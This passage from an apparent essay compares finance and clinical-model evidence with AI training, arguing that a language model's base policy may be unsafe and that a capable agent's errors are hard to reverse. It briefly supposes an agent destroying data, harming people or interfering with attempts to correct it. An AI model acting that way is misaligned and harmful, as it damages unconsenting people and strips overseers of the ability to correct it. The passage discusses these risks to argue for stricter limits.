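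Simple and complex models similarly did about equally well in medical studies with around a thousand patients, but a boosted-tree model trained on hundreds of thousands of hospital stays clearly beat a hand-calculated warning score. Hospitals that refused to use anything more complex than the score would have missed patients who were getting worse.

AI systems also differ from these cases because they may lack a good default. An index fund or an equal split is tested and already gives investors most of what they want, but a language model's base policy may be neither safe nor useful. Before developers train it to follow instructions, the model may continue a question with more questions, or repeat dangerous material from its training data. Staying close to the base policy could preserve these faults, so the finance results give little reason to prefer it. Developers could instead use an earlier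 model with a good safety record as the default, but that record would cover only the tasks the model was used for and the capabilities it had at the time.

A capable AI agent's mistakes may be much harder to reverse than an investor's. An investor who holds shares without borrowing can lose at most the money invested, and can switch strategy the next month. An agent with access to important computer systems could destroy data, harm people who never agreed to the risk, or interfere with attempts to correct the agent. This justifies stricter limits than an investor would need, even if the agent does better than the default nearly all the time. Finance researchers could compare strategies over hundreds of months, including months when optimizers failed badly. Nobody can collect a similar record of permanent failures, so evidence on where to set the limits has to come from smaller failures,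 controlled tests and theory.
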